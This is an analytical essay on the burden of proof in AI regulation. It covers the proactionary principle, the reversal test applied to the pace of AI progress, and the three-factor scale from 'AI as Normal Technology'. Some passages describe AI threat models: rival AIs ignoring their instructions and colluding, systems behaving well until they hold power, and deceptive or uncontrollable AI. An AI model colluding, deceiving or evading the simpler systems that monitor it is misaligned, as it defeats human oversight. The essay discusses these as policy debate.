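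The argument about knowledge is that regulators have incomplete information. Thierer thinks precautionary rules will cover problems that never develop and miss others that nobody anticipated, because engineers discover many faults only by using a product. More adds an argument about incentives. Commenting on an essay by the futurist David Wood, More warned against a central "Department of AI", citing American nuclear regulation as an example of what such agencies do. More thinks these agencies' incentives and their capture by special interests almost always make their regulation harmful.

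Wood might answer that AI companies have incentives of their own, and that a developer who can't foresee how a system will behave can't credibly promise that it is safe. The knowledge argument is a good reason to prefer liability or insurance to detailed rules about how to build AI, but a weaker reason to let a project go ahead when neither its developer nor the regulator knows what it will do.

### When nobody can correct the mistake

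The case for trial and error depends most of all on people being able to correct their errors. Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Makers can correct mistakes in most products by withdrawing and fixing them.

Wood objects, in *The rise of AI* (2023), that trial and error works for local "harm" but not for global "ruin", much the same distinction that Taleb and his co-authors draw. More replied that the principle allows for caution, and pointed to proposals to hold AI's creators and users accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. These remedies would not work if nobody survived to use them. Even if people did survive, a company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than that in court, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it take full account of a harm a hundred times larger.

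More and Wood also disagreed about how likely ruin is. More's essay on existential risk listed eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, among them that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If catastrophe requires all eight, and each independently has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, such as through a design flaw, a hack or an unforeseen interaction with other AIs, so the probabilities add up. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total chance of almost 10%.

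More conceded much of this. He had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities of the conditions and had listed obstacles to disaster instead, and he agreed that adding probabilities makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the specific scenario in which AI kills everyone. Even there, multiplying is safe only if the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't, because a system that can improve itself would also be harder to control.

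A decentralist could still argue that large disasters usually follow smaller ones, which give people time to learn. The argument depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If systems misbehave only when they are capable enough to get away with it, years of experience with weaker ones may give little warning.

### Can severity outweigh the presumption?

More's proportionality rule seems to leave room for restricting activities that pose catastrophic risks. It allows restrictions where an activity's potential impact has "both significant probability and severity", and it discounts harms according to how feasible it is to adapt to them. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so the rule would not discount that harm.

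The difficulty is that More does not define "significant". In the earlier example, a restriction costs 10 and halves a possible loss of 1,000, so it is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 2% chance of being real. If the chance is 5%, the restriction prevents an expected loss of 25. But if "significant" means at least 10%, More's rule forbids the restriction. The rule would still forbid it if the possible loss were 100,000, because on this reading severity cannot make up for a probability below the cutoff.

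On the other reading, a probability is significant if it is high enough, given the severity, to justify the cost of acting. More's introduction to the principle supports this reading, since it favors measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts". Severity can then outweigh the presumption, and the rule becomes much the same as the ordinary threshold *C*/(*eL*). The presumption only settles ties, in favor of letting the company build.

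More's rules on priorities don't settle which reading is right. They favor irreversible harms over passing ones, which helps the planner, and immediate, proven and more certain threats over others, which helps the decentralist. Suppose an agency can take only one of two measures. One will certainly save 1,000 lives, and the other will remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. He tells the agency to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which is the second, but also to put proven threats before hypothetical ones, which favors the first. Expected value already allows for uncertainty, so giving further priority to the more certain threat counts the uncertainty twice.

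### Fuller's version

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology (the study of how societies produce knowledge) at the University of Warwick, has developed a more collective version of More's idea. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he proposes that the proactionary principle govern innovation in general, with precaution as a "side constraint". People who want to enforce precaution in a particular case would have to justify it. He calls this roughly the opposite of the arrangement in European Union law.

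Fuller's reason is that laboratory tests, simulations and clinical trials can never replace what people learn by trying something in the world, especially when an innovation combines several technologies that scientists usually study separately. Some people will get hurt as a result. Fuller accepts this openly, summarizing the principle as "No pain, no gain". Where supporters of precaution see an irreversible loss, Fuller wants societies to work out adequate compensation for the errors they will inevitably make.

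More's principle is mainly about leaving people free to experiment, and its rule on tradeoffs lets them choose their own risks where feasible. Fuller is more willing to let society learn from experiments on people who did not choose to take part. When Facebook manipulated the news feeds of about 700,000 users to study their emotions, Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had promised to share the results. Perhaps they would have, but Facebook could have asked them first. The lack of consent is a far more serious objection for superintelligence, which might leave nobody to compensate. Fuller can answer that failing to adapt to a changing world might also lead to extinction. That is a reason to keep innovating in general, but a society can do so while postponing one technology.

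Fuller also observes that backers of large engineering projects tend to overestimate the benefits, which offsets their underestimates of the costs and gets the projects finished. But the two mistakes cancel out only by luck, and the same optimism gets bad projects finished too.

### A default for AI policy

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued for a milder version of the idea. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, defends an "innovation principle". The principle holds that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks", so governments should encourage them and regulate only where markets, courts and existing laws won't be enough. For example, Castro and McLaughlin accepted safety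 rules for self-driving cars but objected to a taxi group's proposal that New York ban the cars for 50 years to protect jobs.

The innovation principle sensibly starts from a base rate, but the record of innovations in general is little guide to an unusual one. Castro and McLaughlin accepted precaution for nuclear power because a mistake there could be catastrophic, so they needed to show that advanced AI did not belong in the same class. Their evidence for this was thin even in 2019. They called Elon Musk's warnings "nonsense" and quoted two AI experts who dismissed the danger, one of whom compared it to accidentally building a space station from Legos.

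Thierer's 2022 essay made the proactionary principle the general default for AI, under the name "permissionless innovation". Under this default, people may experiment without prior approval, and the law treats innovations as innocent until proven guilty. The comparison with criminal trials helps Thierer less than it appears to, because wrongly delaying an AI system may be much less bad than wrongly releasing it. If so, Justice Harlan's reasoning about the two errors would favor a lower standard of proof for restrictions.

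Thierer made an exception for the gravest harms, such as irreversible or catastrophic ones. He thought autonomous weapons, one of the most obvious candidates, qualified. ITIF supported much the same default but had listed a ban on those weapons among its examples of unwise precaution, partly because a ban would slow AI research.

By 2025, Thierer was concentrating on state legislation. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Thierer asked Congress for a national AI framework and warned against the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says Thierer would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". That test is harder for planners to meet than the 2022 exception, because a catastrophe expected in ten years would not qualify, however severe. Right-to-compute laws put a related presumption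 into statute.

The argument turned more directly to superintelligence in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to its prison sentences of up to 20 years, its new cabinet department and its open-ended pause, and argue that it would damage the economy, national security and free speech. The objection to an open-ended pause fits More's revision rule well, and the danger of state power is also serious. But a planner could meet some of these objections with a shorter pause and narrower powers, and the objections don't show that superintelligence would be safe.

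Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) responds to warnings from inside the industry. It begins with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who personally put the chance above 10%. Castro still opposes slowing down, as his title makes clear. Hubinger's figure is a judgment, not a measurement, so a strict reader of More's objectivity rule could set it aside. But if only measurements count, no one could meet the burden of proof for an unprecedented system until it was too late to matter.

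Some people who favor rapid development have become more open to government testing. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that people used to see such testing as the enemy of fast progress, and argue that American dominance in AI will require better understanding, testing and security. According to the Civitas Institute, the White House considered reviewing models before their release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that a process like the Food and Drug Administration's might be necessary.

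Testing and approval would affect the burden of proof differently. If a developer gave its model to government testers but could still release it unless they found a serious danger, the burden of persuasion would stay with the restrictor. Under an approval process like the one for drugs, a developer whose tests were inconclusive would have to keep the model off the market.

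## The reversal test: checking both sides for status quo bias

Status quo bias means preferring an option merely because it is the current one. People who put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change may have a good reason to favor the current arrangement, or they may just be used to it. Psychologists and economists have found that this bias is common.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked the students to imagine inheriting from a great-uncle and to choose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, they inherited money and could invest it freely. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put a significant part of the portfolio into one of these investments, and the students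 decided whether to leave it there. Taxes and commissions on a change would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version.

In the neutral version, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the great-uncle already held the bonds, and fell to 21% when he held something else. The groups were small, and only 19 students saw the version where he held the bonds, but the same ordering appeared for 46 of the 66 options in the study. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that making one of two equally popular options the status quo would split the choices 59 to 41 in its favor.

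Another of their questions involved a quantity that could take many values, as the pace of AI development can. The students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 in an earlier drought, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. They had the same information about how much water everyone needed in both cases.

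Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in three, including the investment question, but not convincingly in one about the color of a car. They point out that keeping the status quo can be rational, for instance when changing is expensive or the alternatives are uncertain. They also distinguish status quo bias from omission bias, a preference for inaction over action. Either bias could affect someone who opposes slowing AI down, because a slowdown would change the present pace and require a government to act.

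### Asking about the opposite change

More asks people to treat natural and technological risks alike. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) ask for similar consistency about changes in opposite directions. They consider a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Critics of such enhancement had feared that cleverer people would be bored more easily, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would then be good to lower everyone's intelligence by some safe method.

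Most of them would presumably say no. In that case, they think human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a value from which a small move either way makes things worse. Few of a quantity's possible values are local optima, so it would be surprising if the current value happened to be one. Bostrom and Ord therefore say that people who reject a change in both directions must explain why the present value is best. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

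A person who would welcome the opposite change doesn't have to explain why the status quo is about right. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he thought parents should be "open to the unbidden", and Bostrom and Ord accept that he may pass their test, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. The President's Council on Bioethics, by contrast, worried about the effects of much longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones, but never explained why the present length should be about right.

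### Reasons for keeping the present value

Bostrom and Ord allow several ways to meet the challenge but think they all fail for intelligence. One is to argue that evolution has already brought a trait close to its best value. This is probably true of the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or small. The argument is weaker for traits that evolved in different conditions. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms them now that food is plentiful. Evolution also favors whatever helps people reproduce, which may not make them happy.

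Transition costs can also be a reason to keep the status quo. The United States might be right to keep its system of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would pay for new school curricula only once, while the benefits of higher intelligence would be permanent.

A defender of the status quo can also appeal to risk, but only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the results might be better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as literature and music.

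Fairness raises a harder problem if only rich people could afford the enhancement. Bostrom and Ord ask whether slight brain damage to the rich would make things better, and anyone who says no must explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best. But Bostrom and Ord concede that the argument doesn't work for people of average welfare. Making such a person either better or worse off increases inequality, so their current position is a local optimum for equality.

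Some people would reject the demand for reasons altogether. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay on bioethics, suggests that humans evolved to resist change because untried actions have unforeseeable consequences, so people may be right to resist a change even if they cannot say why. This is possible, but the same argument would justify keeping bad customs as well as good ones. It also helps decentralists less than they might expect, because the essay favors slow change over rapid change, which is closer to the planners' position on AI.

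### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test for people who say that transition costs or risks justify keeping the present value. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would take the therapy. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Bostrom and Ord ask whether we should then add poison to the water to prevent that increase.

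Bostrom and Ord think adding poison to the water would be absurd. If we leave the water alone, we end up with the same enhanced population as if we had used the therapy and there had never been any poison. Someone who accepts that population in the story therefore has a strong reason to accept the enhancement today. A person who judges, all things considered, that we should leave the water alone has already taken into account the risks and drawbacks of greater intelligence.

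The story separates two ideas of the status quo. Taking the therapy keeps intelligence at its present level, while leaving the water alone lets events run their course without intervention. A person who switches from one to the other when the poison disappears is not consistently attached to either.

### Clarke's criticism

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden it imposes. He also thinks they miss one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

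The burden of proof is unclear. Bostrom and Ord ask the defender of the status quo to explain why our position "cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". But someone might think that either adding or subtracting 20 IQ points would be bad without ruling out that a change of some other size would help. They also ask for a "good reason" in one place and a "strong justification" in another. A court would treat these as different standards of proof, and a person could meet one but not the other.

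Their replies also leave out the possibility that something is worth keeping because people are attached to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the residents chose one very similar to the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient, but the residents may simply have loved their town. People could feel the same way about jobs and schools that AI might transform, and it would be odd to call that attachment a mistake in reasoning.

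The test is limited in range too. Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan, but many questions about AI are not about such quantities. For example, a law can require developers to get a licence or not, and it is hard to say what the opposite of a licence would be. The test also concerns consequences, so it cannot fully answer someone who objects that a company has no right to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

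### Testing the pace of AI

Bostrom and Ord did not discuss the pace of AI development in their paper, but their test is fairly easy to apply to it if we define the pace as how much the best systems improve each year. Suppose someone opposes a slowdown because it would delay new medicines. If they say a faster pace would be better, as many enthusiasts would, they pass the test. If they say a faster pace would also be bad, perhaps because schools and regulators could not keep up, they have to explain why the present pace is about right.

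A decentralist could answer with something like the argument from evolution. Thousands of investors, engineers and customers influence the pace, and each has some knowledge of the costs and benefits. This answer has a similar weakness. Companies compete for profit, and a company has a reason to go too fast because it would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and a reason to go too slowly because it receives only part of the benefit from a new medicine. We have no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

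Someone who wants to halve the pace has already said that the present one is not best, so they pass the test as it stands. We can still ask whether a quarter of the present pace would be better than half and, if not, why the improvement would stop at half. The present pace may have influenced their idea of a reasonable one, much as the previous commissioner's figure partly influenced how much water the students gave the town. A better answer would refer to something that depends on the pace, such as how long researchers have to test each generation of systems. If they need a year and a new generation now arrives every six months, halving the pace would give them enough time, and slowing further would delay the benefits without making the tests much better.

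The size of the change also matters. Suppose AI's net benefits rise to a single peak as the pace increases and then fall. Someone who rejects both a 5% increase and a 5% decrease is then committed to the very precise claim that the best pace is within 5% of the present one. Someone who rejects both doubling and halving the pace need only think that the best pace is between half and twice the present one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive about large changes, and planners usually propose large ones.

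Bostrom (2026), one of the test's inventors, took up the question of timing two decades later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 years if it worked, because it would cure ageing. If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

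Bostrom then allows for safety research, which makes waiting more attractive. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability sooner than we otherwise would, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. On this view, the present pace could be too slow at one stage and too fast at another, so we would need to ask about each stage separately.

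The model counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would look much worse if the model also counted future generations. Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this narrower view is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances. Even if one rejects Bostrom's assumptions, he does give reasons for preferring a different date, and the reversal test requires only that.

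### A chip shortage

The double reversal test needs a natural event that changes the pace of AI progress. Suppose AI systems now improve by 10 points a year on some measure, and a chip shortage reduces this to 5. Should the government pay for more efficient training methods to bring the pace back to 10?

Suppose a defender of the present pace says yes. When the shortage ends, the new methods will still exist, and the pace will rise to 20 unless the government holds companies back. If the defender would allow this, they have a reason to support paying for those methods now, without a shortage. If they would hold the pace at 10, they are consistent, but they have accepted an enforced limit on AI development, which few decentralists would want.

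Some defenders would let the shortage run its course. When the chips came back, companies would want to return from 5 to 10. After several years at 5, the old pace might seem reckless, just as 20 might seem reckless today. A defender who would accept both 5 during the shortage and 10 afterward wants the government to leave companies alone, rather than to keep any particular pace. This is a reasonable position, but it depends on arguments about what governments do with their powers, such as Bostrom's warning that enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, much more than on how many medicines AI would discover at 10 points a year.

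The shortage tests planners too. Someone who wants to cut the pace to 5 today should also want to keep it at 5 when the chips return. Someone who would support a limit after the shortage but opposes the same limit now may only prefer whatever pace they are used to, or they may have learned something in between. If researchers had used the slower years to find better ways of controlling AI, a planner could also oppose a pace of 10 today and accept it later without being inconsistent. The poison story avoids this complication because the therapy and the poison keep intelligence at its old level until the poison disappears.

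### Which status quo?

"The status quo" can mean the present state of the world or the present rate of change. With AI, nobody can preserve both. Suppose the best system scores 100 this year and would score 110 next year at the present rate. Stopping at 100 would preserve the level but change the rate, while continuing to 110 would do the reverse. Halving the rate would bring the score to 105. A planner can describe this slowdown as a smaller change to the world, and a decentralist can describe it as a drastic change in policy.

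Even keeping the same rate of progress could require a new restriction. If AI systems do more of the research, next year's score might be 115 without any change in the law, and someone who wanted to keep progress at 10 points a year would have to slow it down.

| What stays the same | Next year's score | Who wants a change |
|---|---|---|
| The capability of the best systems | 100 | Anyone who builds a stronger system |
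| The rate of progress | 110 | Anyone who wants to go faster or slower |
| The law | Perhaps 115 | Anyone who wants a new restriction |

Planners can therefore claim the presumption by choosing the first row, and decentralists by choosing the last. Neither choice is safe merely because it keeps something the same. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, criticizes people who assume that keeping technology as it is is safe, but accepts that moving ahead can be more dangerous.

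The reversal test doesn't determine which row to use, and the choice of row affects who has to explain themselves. If the quantity is capability, anyone who wants to stop at today's level has to explain why. For example, the proposed treaty against premature superintelligence would let people keep current, safe applications, so its supporters should be able to say why they would not withdraw those as well. They have a good answer, which is that people have used these systems without a catastrophe and have no such experience with superintelligence. If the quantity is the rate of progress, the people who have to explain themselves are those who want to keep going at the present speed. The treaty's supporters pass this version easily because they want to slow down.

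A slowdown would become the status quo once it had lasted a few years. If the 59 to 41 split in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate carried over to politics, an otherwise evenly divided legislature would vote to keep the slowdown. The legislature could require it to expire unless renewed, but expiry would then be the default, and omission bias might favor ending a slowdown that was still needed.

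The test is most useful against someone who opposes every change to the pace of AI progress and has never asked why the present pace should be best. But failing it is only evidence of bias. A defender of the present pace who cannot explain why it is best may still be right, and if they are wrong, the test does not show whether we should go faster or slower. The test also does little to challenge the most committed people in this dispute. A decentralist who wants AI to advance faster and a planner who wants it to advance more slowly both pass, since neither thinks the present pace is best. If the evidence does not settle which of them is right, they still need a rule for who has to prove what.

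## AI as Normal Technology: a higher bar for extraordinary measures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the more drastic a restriction on AI is, the heavier the burden of proof for it should be. This rule follows from the view of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They expect people to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and to stay in control of it. If they are right, governments will usually have time to notice problems and respond.

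### One policy for two possible futures

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong, and they doubt that experts will ever agree. This makes it hard for governments to choose a policy, because one that helps in one future may do damage in the other. If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it would make sense to let only a few closely watched organizations build it. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy would give those organizations a great deal of power, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what powerful people will do with AI. Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread power more widely but would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

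Narayanan and Kapoor think governments cannot choose between policies on AI catastrophe by comparing the expected loss from each. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. This should appeal to people who cannot decide between the two pictures of AI, such as Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade people who see AI differently.

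Reducing the uncertainty is useful in either future. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments fund research on how criminals use AI, monitor AI failures, and count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits.

*AI as Normal Technology* mainly recommends resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Resilience includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections, technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. The paper contrasts it with nonproliferation, which tries to prevent harm by limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous technology. It argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the methods for building AI are widely known and the cost keeps falling, and that it would leave everyone dependent on a few models. In the 2000s, worms spread through Microsoft Windows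 because so many computers had the same flaws, and a flaw in a model that thousands of products relied on could do similar damage.

One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience plan fails their own test. They want governments to promote competition, partly through open models, and they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind could only stop new releases, not recall models that people had already downloaded, so each release gives up some of the option value that makes caution attractive.

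### The three-factor scale

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He concluded that AI is not normal, and seemed to support "extraordinary regulations" that would stop companies from selling products the government considered too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, where they try to define "extraordinary" as a matter of degree that depends on three factors.

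| Factor | A measure is more extraordinary if | Why it then needs a stronger justification |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | It responds to harm that people anticipate, when nobody has yet demonstrated any | The harm may never occur, or may take a different form |
| Responsibility | It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm | Toolmakers and ordinary users lose something because a few others might misuse the tool |
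| Process | It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration | Normal procedures make those who restrict liberty answerable to the public |

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more of them it has, the higher the bar. The bar also rises if a less restrictive measure, such as investing in resilience, could deal with the same risk.

In legal terms, whoever proposes a restriction always has the burden of persuasion, and the standard of proof varies with the measure. The scale is therefore more flexible than the strict reading of More's proactionary principle, which rules out a restriction whenever the probability of harm is below some cutoff. Kapoor and Narayanan say explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted. They do not say how high the bar should be at any point on the scale, or how to compare a measure that is extreme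 in one respect with one that is mildly extraordinary in all three.

### Three measures on the scale

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and who is asking for it. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening as a form of resilience, but a law requiring it would still be somewhat extraordinary on their scale. It would be partly precautionary, since it would guard against AI-assisted attacks that have not happened, though the existing danger of bioterrorism is also a reason for it. It would burden DNA companies and their customers, nearly all of whom are innocent, but only lightly, because most researchers would get their orders after a short check. If a legislature passed the law in the usual way, the process would not be extraordinary. A modest justification should be enough, and the existing danger probably provides it.

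Suppose AI companies agree to let government experts test each new model for a month before its release. This is a precautionary measure, and it delays a developer because of what other people might do with the product, but the developer has consented and the public waits only a month. A president who arranged the testing by executive order would have bypassed Congress, though this matters less if companies can refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan placed a rumored order of this kind relatively low on the scale, and thought that testing could give defenders time to prepare. But if companies that refuse can expect trouble with their export permits, the testing is not really voluntary and is close to a licence, which is how one legal analysis described American practice in 2026.

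A licensing law for all frontier models (the most capable ones at any time) would forbid companies from releasing such models until an agency approved them. The law would be highly precautionary, because it would apply even to models that nobody has reason to fear. It would also restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, since a refusal would stop the developer from selling the model and everyone else from using it, to thwart a small number of criminals. But the law could be adopted and applied through normal processes, with Congress holding hearings and passing a statute, and courts reviewing the agency's decisions. A president who imposed the same licence through emergency powers would need a much stronger case.

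The scale does not rule out licensing, although its inventors clearly dislike the idea. They fear that a licensing agency would keep needing more power as AI advanced. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop and whether they would restrict open models, require approval for every release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. This is a fair demand, and a planner could meet much of it by writing the limits and an expiry date into the statute.

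The order of the three measures is plausible, but counting the factors alone would not have produced it. Testing under an executive order has all three factors to a small degree, while a licensing statute has only two, both to a large degree. People who use the scale still have to judge how burdensome each restriction is.

### Encryption, software flaws and nuclear weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan defend the higher bar with examples of governments overreacting to new technology. The US government once feared that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It controlled exports of the software, proposed that every product include a backdoor for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis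 of online banking and shopping.

This looks like a clear case of over-planning, but officials feared a kind of harm that societies survive. Criminals who encrypt their messages can do terrible things, but the police can still look for other evidence, and legislators can change the law if the problem gets worse. The example also weakens the fear that governments never give up such powers, because here they gave up several. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a less reassuring precedent, in which terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about the expansion of FBI surveillance.

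Normal lawmaking sometimes corrects an excessive proposal before it takes effect. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. On the three-factor scale, legislators moved the burden from publishers in general to the people responsible for the harm.

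The history of software security is closer to the present dispute, because it also involves machines that outperform people at something dangerous. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would lead a program down each of its possible paths. Both have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. Governments did not ban them, and defenders came to rely on them. Defenders could use them to greater advantage than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems.

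Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wider transition to internet security was painful. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. But programmers could write patches for these failures, and users could install them. Nobody can patch the human body that quickly. If an engineered virus spread widely before anyone had a vaccine, it would kill people before anyone could correct the failure. The software record is good evidence about attacks on computers whose owners can repair them, but weaker evidence about hospitals and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as badly defended. Even for software, they made their 2025 argument against restrictions conditional on the balance continuing to favor defenders.

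Governments accepted extraordinary measures against nuclear weapons, which might have destroyed a civilization. Nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a warning about how demanding such measures can be. But they do not estimate how many wars the effort prevented, and without an estimate we cannot tell whether it was excessive. Their point about feasibility is stronger. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to control, and they see no equivalent for AI. Planners would point to advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but they doubt the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

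These precedents, like all historical examples, come from societies that recovered, because nobody can look back on a disaster that left no survivors. History can show that governments often overreact to new technologies, and roughly how much harm the overreaction did, but not that people will always be able to recover.

### Where resilience may fail

The AI Futures Project, whose plan for a slowdown appeared at the start, doubts that resilience is possible against every danger. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group argues that stronger defenses help against human attackers but not against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. If the defender's AI is misaligned too, the defender has nothing to rely on. In one of the group's scenarios, the United States and China deploy AIs against each other, but the two systems ignore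 their instructions and make a deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch such systems much earlier. In their 2025 account, an AI would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, and simpler, more dependable systems could monitor the more capable ones. They call deception by AI an engineering problem. But early tests would give little warning of a system that behaved well until it had real power, and the decentralists' hope of learning from smaller disasters has the same weakness.

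The two groups found some agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025. Both think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also support transparency, outside audits and more expertise in government. But the AI Futures members expect methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper) arrives and enters use within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The higher bar for extraordinary measures therefore depends on a forecast and would be much harder to defend if that forecast were wrong.

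The two sides also disagree about what to do while the risk is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because its true probability might be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions about how it would spread. Its members object to treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety. The comparison is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor building resilience, which is a form of preparation. But it applies to anyone who would put off every measure aimed specifically at loss of control of AI until the risk is no longer speculative.

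Resilience may also come too slowly. It requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this, and they blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. They still prefer to improve normal policymaking, because that would also help with every later technology. But they reject nonproliferation because governments would probably enforce it badly, while recommending resilience, which governments have so far built badly. If planners must show that a treaty would work with the governments we have, supporters of resilience should have to show that resilience would too.

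### Intrusiveness and the size of the danger

None of the three factors directly measures how bad the harm would be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, makes an argument that applies to the scale, though it does not discuss the scale itself. According to the reply, a risk's priority depends on its probability multiplied by its impact, so a low probability is no reason to neglect a risk with an enormous impact. The reply's most concrete example is a pathogen that somebody designs with AI's help, which requires no rogue AI.

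In the earlier calculations, a larger possible loss lowered the probability of danger needed to justify a restriction. But whether the possible loss is 1,000 or 100,000, a licensing law is equally precautionary, restricts the same innocent people and goes through the same legislature. Someone who looked only at the three factors would demand equally strong evidence in both cases.

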